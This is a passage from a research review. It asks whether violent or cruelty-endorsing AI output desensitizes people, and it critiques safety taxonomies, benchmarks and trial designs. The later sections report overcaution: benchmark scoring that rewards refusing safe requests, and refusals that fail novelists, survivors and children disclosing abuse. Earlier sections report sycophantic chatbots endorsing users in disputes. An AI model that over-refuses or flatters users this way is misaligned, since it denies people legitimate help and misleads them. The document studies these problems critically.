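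These results support the idea that endorsement matters, but they have the same problem as a comparison between a violent story and a refusal. In the experiments with imagined disputes, the non-sycophantic reply told people they were wrong, so the difference may have arisen because praise made one group stubborn or because criticism made the other more apologetic. The experiments also measured only what people said they would do about ordinary quarrels, straight after a single conversation. If the same thing happens with cruelty, a chatbot that tells a bully his victim deserved it could make him less likely to apologise, but nobody has tested that.

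In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some people that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. This made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Sycophancy may therefore be harmful whoever it comes from, and AI may mainly increase how much of it people encounter.

### From machines to other people

Another group of experiments tests for *spillover*, in which a habit or attitude carries over from one setting to another. In these experiments, the user interacts with an AI and then with a person unconnected to it.

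*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which all participants spent two and a half minutes inventing a funny photo caption with GPT-4, which some believed was a person. They then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant, Taylor. Those who thought they had worked with an AI rated it more harshly. The effect was nearly as large when participants believed Taylor would never see the rating (*d* = 0.21 instead of 0.24), so those who thought they had worked with an AI weren't just being less tactful.

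Tey and colleagues also had 946 other people judge captions from both groups, and these judges found the two sets equally funny. So Taylor's joke probably didn't seem worse only because one group had just seen better ones. But giving a weak pun a lower mark is very mild harshness, and may just be more honest. The researchers took the rating immediately and did not check whether the effect lasted.

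*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) describes two preregistered experiments with 4,171 people. Participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they are both selfish. Their partner was always a simple program, though the researchers told half the participants that it was a person. The program always cooperated, never cooperated, chose at random, or copied the participant's previous move. Participants then played ten more rounds with a real person.

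People who thought they had played with a bot cooperated less with a real person afterward. In the first experiment, they were also more likely to suspect that this person was another bot, which could explain the result. The second experiment changed how players were paired, and this difference in suspicion disappeared, but a smaller effect on cooperation remained. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of cooperating had about a 43% chance after playing with a supposed bot.

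The program's behaviour also affected how people treated the next person they played with. In the second experiment, people whose partner had copied their moves or always cooperated were more cooperative with the next person at first, but this difference had disappeared by about the middle of the ten rounds. People whose partner had never cooperated began about as cooperative as those whose partner had chosen at random, then became less cooperative from the fourth round. These effects were about the same size whether people thought the partner was a bot or a person. But the programs couldn't talk, and Harrell and Traeger warn that chatbots may have different effects.

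In *AI-induced indifference*, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people punish selfish behavior after being treated unfairly themselves. An AI or a person first gave each participant an unfair share of money or work. The participant could then give up some money to punish a different person who had behaved selfishly. In all four experiments, participants treated unfairly by an AI were less likely to punish that person than those treated unfairly by a human. In the largest experiment, with 1,004 participants and real money, 64% punished the selfish person after unfair treatment by an AI, compared with 77% after unfair treatment by a human.

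Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed an unfair AI less than an unfair person, which seemed to weaken their desire to punish injustice. They say that an unfair AI can "desensitize" people to human bad behaviour, but they measured choices about punishment, not emotional reactions. The difference could also arise either because an unfair AI makes people indifferent or because an unfair person makes them angry enough to punish the next wrongdoer they meet. A comparison group that had been treated fairly would help show which explanation is right.

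Participants in the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) didn't interact with an AI. In one experiment, 195 people watched a video of a robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind and were more supportive of treating workers harshly, such as by housing them in tiny capsule rooms or replacing their meals with shakes (3.04 against 2.64 on a seven-point scale). Kim and McGill argue that when a machine seems to have feelings, people see it as more like a human and come to see humans as more like machines.

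Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When the robot was also described as having X-ray and infrared vision, the effect reversed, and people who saw it dance thought of others as more human. An emotional robot with superhuman senses presumably no longer seemed humanlike. If this is right, the danger comes from how human an AI appears, and a friendly companion chatbot could do more damage than an obviously nonhuman character such as a carrot with a saw.

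Kim and McGill also had people choose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card, entering them in a prize draw for the card they chose. Participants first read that AI was either good or bad at understanding emotions, then read about poor working conditions at Amazon. Among those who had read that AI was good at understanding emotions, 65% chose the Amazon card, compared with 52% of the others. The difference fits Kim and McGill's theory, but an enthusiastic article about AI might also make a technology company more appealing.

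### The norm leakage hypothesis

Gu and colleagues combine several of these findings into a broader hypothesis, which they call *norm leakage*. They propose that people learn to communicate brusquely with AI and then do the same with one another. A user finds that short commands work as well as polite requests. The chatbot never takes offence, and if it is sycophantic, it rewards him with praise. Over time, he may come to expect the same from people and be annoyed when a colleague asks for a reason or an apology.

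The evidence so far doesn't test this process. Participants in Tey's experiments had two and a half minutes with the chatbot, which is too short to form a habit. They were more demanding when they thought they were talking to an AI, but they weren't significantly less polite, though the hypothesis predicts a loss of politeness. Gu and colleagues write that interacting with bots reduces empathic concern, citing Harrell and Traeger. But Harrell and Traeger measured empathy for the first partner before the game began. They found that people felt less empathy for a robot than for a person, and that this partly accounted for the later drop in cooperation.

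Gu and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits. Nearly all the evidence is short-term. A four-week study linked heavier chatbot use to less socialising, but it had no group that went without AI, so it can't show which caused which. Some users may still be polite to people, especially in close relationships, while others may practise patience with a chatbot. Messaging apps also encouraged people to be brief before chatbots did. Gu and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effects build up over time or whether AI that models good manners would offset them.

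A bigger limitation for this report is that the hypothesis concerns courtesy and reciprocity, and people who become less polite don't necessarily become more tolerant of cruelty. To extend norm leakage to cruelty, researchers would have to show that practising cruelty on a chatbot changes how people treat or judge real victims.

### Moving people towards kindness

Methods that make people more lenient or selfish can also have the opposite effect. Teng's chatbot made people stricter about acts they had at first excused, and Harrell and Traeger found that cooperative bots briefly encouraged cooperation. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) describes an experiment in which 968 Americans each held three conversations about someone's troubles. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group, an instructional video, personal feedback from an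 AI coach, or both the video and the feedback. Practice helped people communicate with empathy. But the session took about 20 minutes, and someone can learn to write a kinder message without feeling more for the person who receives it.

A trial registered in May 2026, *Spillover of Empathy* (Che, Fan and Meng, 2026), is a better test of whether AI can make people kinder to strangers. In the planned trial, 450 to 600 people will have a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot. One group will discuss a neutral topic. The other two will discuss a recent personal experience, one with a high-empathy chatbot and the other with a low-empathy chatbot. Because these two groups will discuss the same kind of thing, a difference between them should be due to the chatbot's manner.

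Each participant then states the longest time, up to 15 minutes, that they would spend helping another participant with a writing task. If the task goes ahead, a computer draws a random time. Participants whose limit is at least that long have to help for the time drawn, and the others don't help. The stated limit affects whether people help but not how long they help, so they have no reason to understate it. The researchers will also measure the quality of the help and how much people donate to charity.

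The registration gives September 2026 as the end date and contains no results. With 150 to 200 people in each group, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.3. If the true effect were the 0.24 that Tey and colleagues found, the chance would be about 55% to 67%, so a null result wouldn't rule out a spillover of that size.

### Which of the five claims the experiments test

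The evidence mostly addresses two of the five claims about what violent AI output might do: that it makes people find cruelty more acceptable and that it changes how they act. That evidence concerns milder kinds of wrongdoing. Participants did not report how common or acceptable other people think cruelty is, and no researcher assigned whole communities to different kinds of AI.

| Claim | Experiments that bear on it | Main gap |
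|---|---|---|
| People feel less when they see suffering | None | Nobody measured reactions to suffering after violent AI output |
| People find cruelty more acceptable | Teng and colleagues: ratings moved towards leniency or strictness, as instructed. Venerina and colleagues: an AI's reasons affected answers to dilemmas. Kim and McGill: more support for harsh treatment of workers after seeing a robot dance | Mild or hypothetical wrongs; uncertain persistence |
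| People think cruelty is more common or more widely approved of | None; Manoli and colleagues asked what people expect of AIs | Nobody measured beliefs about what other people do or approve of |
| People act differently | For the worse: Tey and colleagues, harsher ratings; Harrell and Traeger, less cooperation; Zhang and colleagues, less punishment of selfishness; Cheng and colleagues, less willingness to make amends; Kim and McGill, more choices of an Amazon gift card. For the better: cooperative bots and AI coaching in empathy. No results yet: Che and colleagues | Small stakes, stated intentions or practice exercises, with tests minutes later |
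| A community's norms have changed | None; norm leakage is still a hypothesis | Nobody compared whole communities |

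## How AI harm taxonomies and benchmarks handle normalization

Nobody seems to have tested whether violent AI output numbs people to suffering, but developers and regulators still have to decide what to watch for. Many rely on harm taxonomies (organised lists of the ways AI can hurt people) and benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts with rules for scoring a model's replies). Some of these leave out desensitization, while others include normalization but assume that it happens.

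### Hazard, exposure and harm

A wet floor is a *hazard* because it could hurt someone. Walking across it is an *exposure*, and breaking a wrist in a fall is a *harm*. Most people who cross a wet floor are unhurt, so a manager who logged every crossing as an injury would badly overestimate the danger. Similarly, a violent clip is a hazard, a child watching it is an exposure, and the harm, if there is one, is a change in the child.

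Some taxonomies merge hazard, exposure and harm. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children by the harm done. They filed 62 under a psychological harm called "toxic content exposure", which covers disturbing, violent or age-inappropriate outputs. Their most common harm to the wider population is "toxic content", with 467 incidents, more than a third of the total. They therefore count exposure as a harm under the first label and a hazard as a harm under the second. Many of these incidents surely hurt someone, such as the girls in a Spanish school whose classmates passed round fake nude pictures of them, but the label alone doesn't establish that.

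*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) audited 17 safety taxonomies, filters, benchmarks and policies. Of the 144 categories defined clearly enough to classify, 104 describe what a model produces, 25 describe what the user is trying to do, and only 15 describe the user's condition or the effect on the user. For example, OpenAI's moderation tool has a "violence" category for content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which would include a war report as well as a torture story. All 12 categories in AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, concern unacceptable responses. The rules in Anthropic's usage policy concern users' aims, such as inciting violence.

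This is reasonable for a filter, since software can inspect a text but not the reader's moral attitudes. It becomes a problem when someone treats the number of flags as a measure of harm.

One entry in the audit comes close to describing a normative harm. YAIR, a taxonomy of risks to young people, lists AI's disruptive influence on their social development, ethical judgments and behavioural norms. This category describes effects on people rather than features of text, but it is so broad that almost any change in young people would fit it.

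### A breach of a norm is not a change in it

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 1,500 incidents and issues in AIAAIC, a public repository. It sorts 69 specific harms into nine types. The 11 psychological harms include addiction, trauma and radicalisation, but not desensitization.

The entry closest to normalization is a societal harm, "breach of ethics/values/norms", defined as an actual or perceived violation of established values, norms or standards. A man who jumps a queue and gets shouted at by everyone has breached a norm that people still hold, whereas normalization means that people jump the queue and nobody minds any more. If cruelty became completely normal, nobody would perceive a breach, so there would be nothing to record under this entry.

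Annotators using the taxonomy mark each harm as "actual" if the articles and other sources explicitly state that it happened, and "potential" if they suggest it is reasonably likely. The classification therefore depends on journalists' wording. An annotator who relied on Euronews' English headline about the vegetable clips ("could cause") would mark a potential harm, while one who relied on its Arabic headline ("causes") would mark an actual harm.

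Abercrombie and colleagues use "normalisation" to mean a risk of using taxonomies. They worry that classifying an event as a standard type of harm can make it seem less important than it was to the people it hurt.

### Why finding no cases means little

Unlike that taxonomy, the codebook Jiao and colleagues used has an entry for desensitization. They assigned it to none of the 1,331 incidents.

Jiao and colleagues' collection can't rule out that AI desensitizes children, because it includes only discrete events or episodes that had become public through credible reporting. A fake nude picture produces a victim, a complaint and often a police investigation, while a boy who gradually stops minding other people's pain produces none of these and may not notice the change himself. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method under-counts slowly accumulating harms because these rarely produce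 a reportable event.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose AI had desensitized a million children, and each had a one in ten million chance of appearing in a report that a coder would file under desensitization. The expected number of cases would be 0.1, and the chance of finding none would be

e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

If AI had desensitized nobody, the chance of finding no cases would be 1, which is only about 1.1 times the chance of finding none if it had desensitized a million children.

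The coding rules make a case of desensitization even less likely to appear. Each incident gets at most one code for harm to individuals, usually based on the reported outcome. When a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of talking to a companion chatbot, the coders recorded loss of life, not the psychological changes that came before it. If a desensitized teenager beat someone up, the incident would presumably be coded as bodily injury, and the desensitization would not be counted.

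A category can also have no recorded cases because its label overlaps with another. "Anxiety / distress" has none either, but 36 incidents appear under "emotional distress", so the zero doesn't show that AI has never made a child anxious. A coder classifying the vegetable clips would similarly choose between desensitization and toxic content exposure, and the second doesn't require guessing how the clips affected viewers.

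A few positive cases would also have been weak evidence. Most of the incidents (1,143) came from the OECD monitor, which classed the vegetable clips as "realized harm". A coder who trusted that classification could have recorded a case of desensitization that no one had observed.

### "Normalizes" as a label

*Output benchmarks* score what a model produces without observing any effect on people, but several use words that describe an effect. KORA, one of the child-safety benchmarks that Egal and Taskin audited, defines 26 categories of risk, and ten of the definitions use "normalizes" or a variant of it. One covers content that normalizes harmful or neglectful home conditions, and another content that normalizes extremist views. Whoever scores a reply can judge only whether it treats these things as acceptable, not whether a child who reads it comes to agree.

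*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of manipulative AI behaviour, shows the gap especially clearly. It contains 401 prompts, each with a harmful reply, a safer one and an explanation from an expert annotator. One prompt asks for a hypothetical narrative, written by someone in the legal profession, that portrays war as the best way to resolve international conflicts. The reply does so, and the annotator wrote that it "normalizes violence" and contributes to "societal acceptance of war". But the annotators had only the text, with no evidence of its effect on society.

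To test a model, Asif and colleagues showed it the harmful replies and asked whether they were safe and what kind of harm they involved. The main score, called the Manipulation Resistance Index, is a weighted average of

correct detections / (correct detections + misses)

The formula doesn't count false alarms, so a model that condemned every text on every count would get a perfect 100. The best score was 89.7, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. That score means the model agreed closely with the annotators about texts they had already rejected, but it doesn't measure how often the model would condemn a harmless story or write a harmful one.

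The benchmark also scores how harm develops over time, with half the weight on effects after three months or more. Asif and colleagues did not follow any readers for that long, so the score does not directly measure slow normalization. They acknowledge that they relied on simulated scenarios and expert annotations instead of data on real harm.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that handle both text and images on 6,802 risky scenarios. Three AI judges decided whether the outputs broke detailed content rules, which forbid images that "normalize or celebrate graphic harm", images of animals that "normalize cruelty", and text that normalizes violent pain. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.96 with those of human annotators, so the judges applied the rules much as people would. But both groups rated the outputs, not their effects on people, so their agreement is not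 evidence that the outputs changed anyone.

Lee and colleagues justify their rules on violent, sexual and disturbing images partly by the risk that such images normalize abusive content. The research they cite for these categories is mainly about which unsafe images models generate and how to detect them. They also cite companies' policies, which are a good guide to what the industry regards as unsafe, but relying on them can make a shared assumption look like a finding. If a benchmark adopts a category because companies restrict it, and companies then cite the benchmark, the category can seem well supported even though no one involved has studied how the images affect viewers.

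The violence rules in *REVEAL* (Jindal and Deshpande, 2025) forbid graphic descriptions, glorification, threats and incitement, which a judge can look for in the text, but they don't mention normalization. The researchers used conversations of five to seven turns that began innocently and grew more harmful. With images included, GPT-4o broke the violence rules in 10.9% of conversations, compared with 6.6% when the researchers rewrote the prompts to need no image. Jindal and Deshpande note that the results depend heavily on the policy's wording. When the AI judge reported a breach of the violence rules, human experts agreed about 81% of the time.

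A score on one of these benchmarks measures how often a model broke a particular set of rules, in response to particular prompts, according to particular judges. This is useful for comparing two models or checking whether an update made one worse. If experiments showed that stories with certain features made readers more tolerant of cruelty, a benchmark that counted those features could also help estimate the danger. Nicotine content matters to doctors because research has shown what nicotine does to people, but the equivalent evidence for these benchmarks is still missing.

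### A claim supported by a citation

Researchers who study content moderation sometimes state the effect as background. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected about two million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children, to see what its automated filter missed. Some messages described violence. In one exchange, a player talked about making someone jump off a roof.

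The paper says, with a single citation, that prior research suggests exposure to such messages can increase children's distress while "contributing to desensitization of violent behavior towards others". The study itself could not confirm this because the researchers analysed what players typed and did not measure how anyone reacted. They reviewed 60 conversations that a language model had flagged for threats or violence and confirmed 49 of them. This is good evidence that the hazard exists and that other players could see it.

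The sentence also groups distress with desensitization and leaves unclear whether the same children would experience both. Players wrote the messages, so even a proven effect would be an effect of violent chat in general, not of AI output. Citing this paper as evidence that AI desensitizes children would mean relying on a passing reference to someone else's work on a different question.

### The case for precaution

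Someone could accept all of this and still want to restrict violent AI output. Diffuse harm takes years to appear, and by then nearly everyone may have been exposed, which would leave no good comparison group. If norms against cruelty are hard to rebuild, waiting for proof could be a serious mistake, and losing some gory stories seems minor by comparison.

This argument doesn't need strong evidence of harm, but it does need the restriction to be cheap and effective. In a simple version, a restriction is worthwhile if

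*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the harm is real, *s* is the share of it that the restriction would prevent, *H* is how bad it would be, and *C* is the cost of the restriction. Suppose *p* is 5%, *H* is 100 and *C* is 2, in whatever units one likes. If the restriction prevents all of the harm, the left side is 5, and the restriction is worthwhile. If most users simply turn to films, games or another chatbot, so that it prevents only a fifth, the left side is 1, and it isn't.

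The harm from restricting speech is also uncertain, and part of it is diffuse. Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy includes loss of freedom of expression and "chilling effects", in which a climate of self-censorship deters people such as journalists from speaking out. A rule against anything that might do slow, widespread harm could therefore forbid many restrictions on speech as well.

Fiction is the most obvious loss. Another prompt in Asif and colleagues' benchmark asks for a fictional judge who defends torture. The annotators reject the model's speech about a ticking bomb for legitimizing illegal and unethical acts. But a novel about how respectable people come to accept torture needs a judge whose reasons sound plausible. The text rules in Lee and colleagues' benchmark allow fiction about illegal or dangerous acts if it includes explicit non-endorsement and legal or safety notes, a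 condition few crime novels would meet.

Different rules would hinder historians and journalists. The violence policy that Jindal and Deshpande used forbids language that "refers to or promotes" extremist groups associated with violence or genocide. Taken literally, this would stop a chatbot from explaining who carried out the Holocaust. One of their examples of a harmful exchange begins with a user asking what makes the methods of seal clubbing particularly cruel, which an animal-welfare reporter might also ask. The model's answer was graphic, but a reporter has to know the details to check them.

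Survivors may lose the most from limits on describing violence. Lee and colleagues allow support resources for survivors of sexual violence, and for violence in general they recommend focusing on recovery instead of graphic details. That may suit someone looking for help, but not someone who wants to write down exactly what a prison guard did to him. A refusal could also lead him to think that his experience is unfit to discuss.

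Egal and Taskin found no category for a child who tells a chatbot that somebody is hurting her, though many systems list child abuse as forbidden content. They point out that the filters they audited block, filter or refuse flagged messages, and that suppressing a disclosure makes matters worse.

Benchmarks can hide these drawbacks of caution. On Lee and colleagues' risk scale, a refusal scores 0 and a harmless answer scores 1, so a model can improve its average by refusing requests it could have handled safely. Jindal and Deshpande tried to balance safety and usability by taking the harmonic mean of the breach rate and the refusal rate, where lower is better. But when two numbers are very different, their harmonic mean stays close to the smaller one. In single-turn tests, Phi 3.5V refused 57% of requests and scored 7.45, which was better than the 9.05 for Llama 3.2, which refused 13%. A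 model that refused everything would never break a rule and so would get a perfect score of zero. Many of the refusals in the tests were right, because the researchers had designed the requests to draw out harmful replies. Measuring the drawbacks of caution would require a second set of prompts from people with good reasons to ask about violence.

Precaution is a stronger reason to stop a video app from recommending gore to 12-year-olds who never asked for it than to refuse to help an adult write a war novel. The children would lose little, while the novelist would lose more and could still find plenty of violence in any bookshop.

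### What an entry should record

A taxonomy could include desensitization and normalization without implying that anyone has shown them to happen. Each entry would need to state the *mechanism*, meaning what kind of output is supposed to cause the change and how, and the *outcome*, meaning the change in people that would count as harm. It would also give a grade for the evidence:

- **0:** someone has proposed the effect, but no relevant study exists.
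- **1:** the evidence comes from other media, or from AI experiments on a milder or different outcome.
- **2:** a randomized experiment with AI output has found the stated outcome.
- **3:** other teams have repeated the result, and the change lasts and appears outside the laboratory.

Finally, the entry would say what evidence would *remove* it. Otherwise a harm that nobody can observe will stay on the list for ever, because no incident report could ever count against it. Here is how two entries might look today:

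| Field | Desensitization | Normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Repeatedly reading or watching violent AI output weakens the emotional response to suffering | A chatbot that excuses or praises cruelty makes it seem more acceptable |
| Outcome | A lasting weaker response to real suffering, which makes people less likely to help | A lasting rise in how acceptable people find real cruelty |
| Evidence grade | 1: conflicting results from films and games | 1: chatbots have shifted judgments of milder wrongs |
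| What would remove it | Precise studies of heavy users that rule out any drop large enough to matter | Precise studies of such conversations that rule out any rise large enough to matter |

The grade would replace the choice between "actual" and "potential", so people could no longer turn a potential harm into an actual one by writing a bolder headline. It would also help people decide how burdensome a restriction can be. A grade of 1 might justify changing what an app recommends to children, but it's a weak reason to refuse a novelist's request.

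If an entry stayed at 0 or 1 for several years, the taxonomy's maintainers could move it to a separate list of open questions. This would stop others from citing its presence in the taxonomy as evidence and show researchers which studies nobody has done.

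## Designing a study that could settle the question

Even a good randomized experiment on violent AI output wouldn't show how often a model produces such material, how many people read it, or whether a whole community has changed. A full evaluation would take five steps: auditing what the model writes, estimating who reads how much of it, running a randomized study, monitoring the population, and applying a decision rule fixed before anyone sees the data.

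Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, want AI developers to test their products before release and then watch for harms that appear only in use, as drug and aircraft makers already do. They cite a review which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for interactive fiction, and some adults use it for violent role-play. The company is choosing among three models. The standard one writes graphic violence and sometimes presents it as admirable. The non-endorsing model writes equally graphic scenes but never praises cruelty. The restrained model doesn't praise cruelty either, and it cuts away from graphic detail, as a film might. It doesn't lecture, because players would take a lecture as disapproval of them.

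### Auditing what the models write

The audit checks whether the three models differ in the intended ways. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticize AI researchers for often going straight from a vague concept to a scoring tool. They recommend writing an explicit definition first, then building instruments to apply it. For "endorses cruelty", the definition might cover a narrator who praises the torturer, a plot that mocks anyone who objects, and a chatbot that steps out of the story to say the victim deserved it. The instrument could be a set of instructions for human coders. Writing the definition down lets novelists or torture survivors dispute it without having to understand the software.

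Coders should read whole role-plays. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reply can be harmless on its own but worrying as part of a pattern, and that some behaviour appears only after several turns. A chatbot might describe a prisoner's pain with sympathy at first and echo the user's contempt for him forty messages later.

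Two people should code the same transcripts independently. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. By convention, firm conclusions require an alpha above 0.80. Jiao and colleagues reached 0.73, enough for only tentative conclusions, when they sorted AI incidents by type of harm.

Coders can also agree with each other and still be wrong. If they give every bloody scene a high score for endorsement, they are measuring gore instead. Wallach and colleagues call the relevant check *discriminant validity*, which means that a measure of one thing shouldn't simply track another.

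Changing one trait of a model can change others. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a chatbot's internal calculations to make it more or less eager to befriend its users. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the least eager setting they tested to 89% at the most eager. A model trained not to praise torture might likewise become less agreeable about everything, and any difference between the trial's groups could then be due to that broader change.

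The models also have to keep leaving out the praise or gore when players ask for it. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked a chatbot to change its manner. Chatbots whose manner was set by written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the internally adjusted model shifted by less than 0.25.

Rare behaviour is easy to miss. If coders find no endorsement in 300 role-plays, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 1,000 cases a day on a service with 100,000 role-plays a day.

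Even a perfect audit describes only the text, not its effect on players.

### Estimating who reads how much

Suppose the service has a million users, and 20,000 of them play violent scenes for a total of 100,000 hours a month. That averages six minutes per user, but five hours per person who plays violent scenes. If the most active 2,000 account for half the time, they average 25 hours each. A trial that assigned everyone six minutes a month would test a dose that hardly anyone gets.

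The company's logs are the best source for these figures, but they don't show what players do on other services, and children may have lied about their age. Public collections such as WildChat are a poor substitute because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, their conversations may not represent typical users.

Companies guard their logs to protect users' privacy and their own secrets. As a compromise, researchers could write a program that classifies the conversations, and the company could run it on its own computers and share only the totals. An outside auditor should repeat the count on a random sample, and the contract should let the researchers publish whatever they find.

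Some researchers work with company staff. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment on ChatGPT with 981 people, and four of the paper's eleven authors worked at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Kirk and colleagues used a version of Llama, a model that anyone can download. This gave them full control, but the model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. In a role-play study, a weaker model might write duller scenes with weaker effects.

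Exposure figures show whom to recruit and how much to assign. They can't show that the exposure does anything.

### Eight weeks with one of three models

The researchers recruit adults who already play violent scenes, so the study doesn't introduce anyone to violent role-play. They randomly assign each participant to one of the three models for eight weeks. Everyone plays four twenty-minute sessions a week, close to what the average role-player already does. Because any numbing may have happened years ago, a finding of no effect wouldn't show that the standard model is safe for newcomers.

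The difference between the standard and non-endorsing groups estimates the effect of endorsement. The difference between the non-endorsing and restrained groups estimates the effect of graphic detail, since neither model praises cruelty. But if acceptance of cruelty rises equally in all three groups, the researchers won't know whether role-play or something in the news caused it. Fang and colleagues had this problem because all their participants used a chatbot. The participants became less lonely and socialized less, but the cause could have been the holidays or the season. A fourth group with tense but non-violent scenes would help, although many of its members might look for violence elsewhere.

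The main outcome for endorsement is how acceptable players find borderline acts of real cruelty, and for graphic detail it is how unpleasant they find documentary footage of suffering. The researchers also ask what players think other adults approve of, and offer them a £10 bonus that they can keep or give to a charity for torture survivors. They take every measurement before assignment, after eight weeks, and eight weeks after that. During the second eight weeks, players go back to whatever they used before, so any difference between the groups that remains at the end has lasted after they stopped using the assigned models.

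A study with only one session could overestimate some effects and miss others. Kirk's participants at first rated the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Four weeks of repeated sessions with friendlier chatbots also raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points, while in a parallel study a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

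The delayed measurement matters because effects can fade. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single chatbot session for people upset about a breakup. The benefit over the control group was still detectable after a month (*d* = 0.26) but smaller than after a week.

The main analysis should compare people by the model they were assigned, not by how much they used it. In Fang's experiment, average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day, and heavier users ended up lonelier, but they chose how long to chat, so the extra use may not have caused the loneliness.

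### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect the researchers want to be able to detect. The value of *z*₁ depends on how often they will accept a false positive, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of *z*₂ depends on the study's *power*, its chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*, and is 0.84 for 80% power. For *d* = 0.2,

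*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

Halving *d* quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570 people per group. Teng and colleagues calculated that 35 people would be enough to compare their persuasive chatbot with the control, assuming a *d* of 0.5. They needed fewer people partly because each person experienced both chatbots, but their study would probably have missed an effect of 0.1.

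If acceptability ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a *d* of 0.1 is 3 points on a 100-point scale. Researchers sometimes choose 0.1 because they have no clear basis for another figure, as *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* did when comparing surveys from 43 countries. Medicine offers a better model. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, the smallest difference that matters for back pain is 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because that is where patients start to say they feel "slightly better". For cruelty, researchers would first have to measure the equivalent, which might be the smallest rise in acceptance that makes people noticeably less likely to object when someone mocks a victim.

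### Showing that an effect is negligible

A study that finds no significant effect hasn't shown that the effect is absent, but Lakens (2017) says in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often draw that conclusion. To support a claim that the effect is negligible, they need an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. If the limits are −0.1 and 0.1, the data must show both that the effect is above −0.1 and that it is below 0.1.

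Suppose the true effect is zero. For an 80% chance of passing both checks, the researchers can afford a 10% chance of failing each, which raises *z*₂ to 1.28. Each check looks in only one direction, so *z*₁ falls to 1.645:

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,710

Three groups therefore need about 5,130 people. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, the role-play sessions alone would cost about £660,000. If ratings before and after correlate at 0.6, adjusting for each person's first rating would remove 36% of the variation and reduce each group from 1,710 people to about 1,090.

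The figure of 1,710 may be too low because it assumes that the true effect is zero. If the effect is small but not zero, such as 0.05, the study needs nearly 5,000 people per group, before any adjustment, to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within the limits.

### Dropout and switching

Dropout biases the results most when the groups lose different kinds of people. Suppose a tenth of each group are squeamish and rate the acceptability of torture at 3 out of 100, while the rest average 33, so every group starts with an average of 30. If the squeamish players quit only the standard group, its average rises to 33 without anyone changing their mind. That is a *d* of 0.1, the same size as the effect the study is designed to detect. Adjusting for first ratings would correct this error, but it wouldn't help if people left because the scenes had made them less tolerant of cruelty.

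Kirk and colleagues paid bonuses for completed weeks and let people miss one session a week. About 91% of those who started were still taking part at the end, with no difference between groups. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and only 37% answered again about a year later. The researchers adjusted statistically for who returned, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about the people who didn't. To end with 1,710 people per group, a trial would have to recruit about 1,880 per group at 91% retention, or 4,600 at 37%.

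Players who stop using their assigned model should still get the later surveys. In their main analysis, the Character.AI researchers similarly kept 108 returning participants who had given up chatbots.

Players in the restrained group can also find graphic scenes elsewhere. If 30% of them get as much as the non-endorsing group does, a true effect of 0.1 will look like 0.07, and detecting it will take about 3,200 people per group instead of 1,570. Use of other tools also makes it easier to pass an equivalence test, so the researchers might call graphic detail harmless when many people in the restrained group were reading it too. They should ask players every week about their use of other tools and, with permission, check records of app use.

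The diluted result is still useful to the company, because real customers would switch too. To estimate the effect of the graphic detail itself, the researchers can divide the result by the proportion who didn't switch, which gives 0.07 / 0.7 = 0.1. This assumes that the restrained model affects players only by reducing the graphic detail they read, and not, for example, by annoying them.

### Consent and research with minors

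Participants need to know beforehand that they will read graphic violence and that researchers will analyse their conversations. Knowing the hypothesis could change participants' answers, so with an ethics committee's approval, researchers can withhold it and explain it afterwards.

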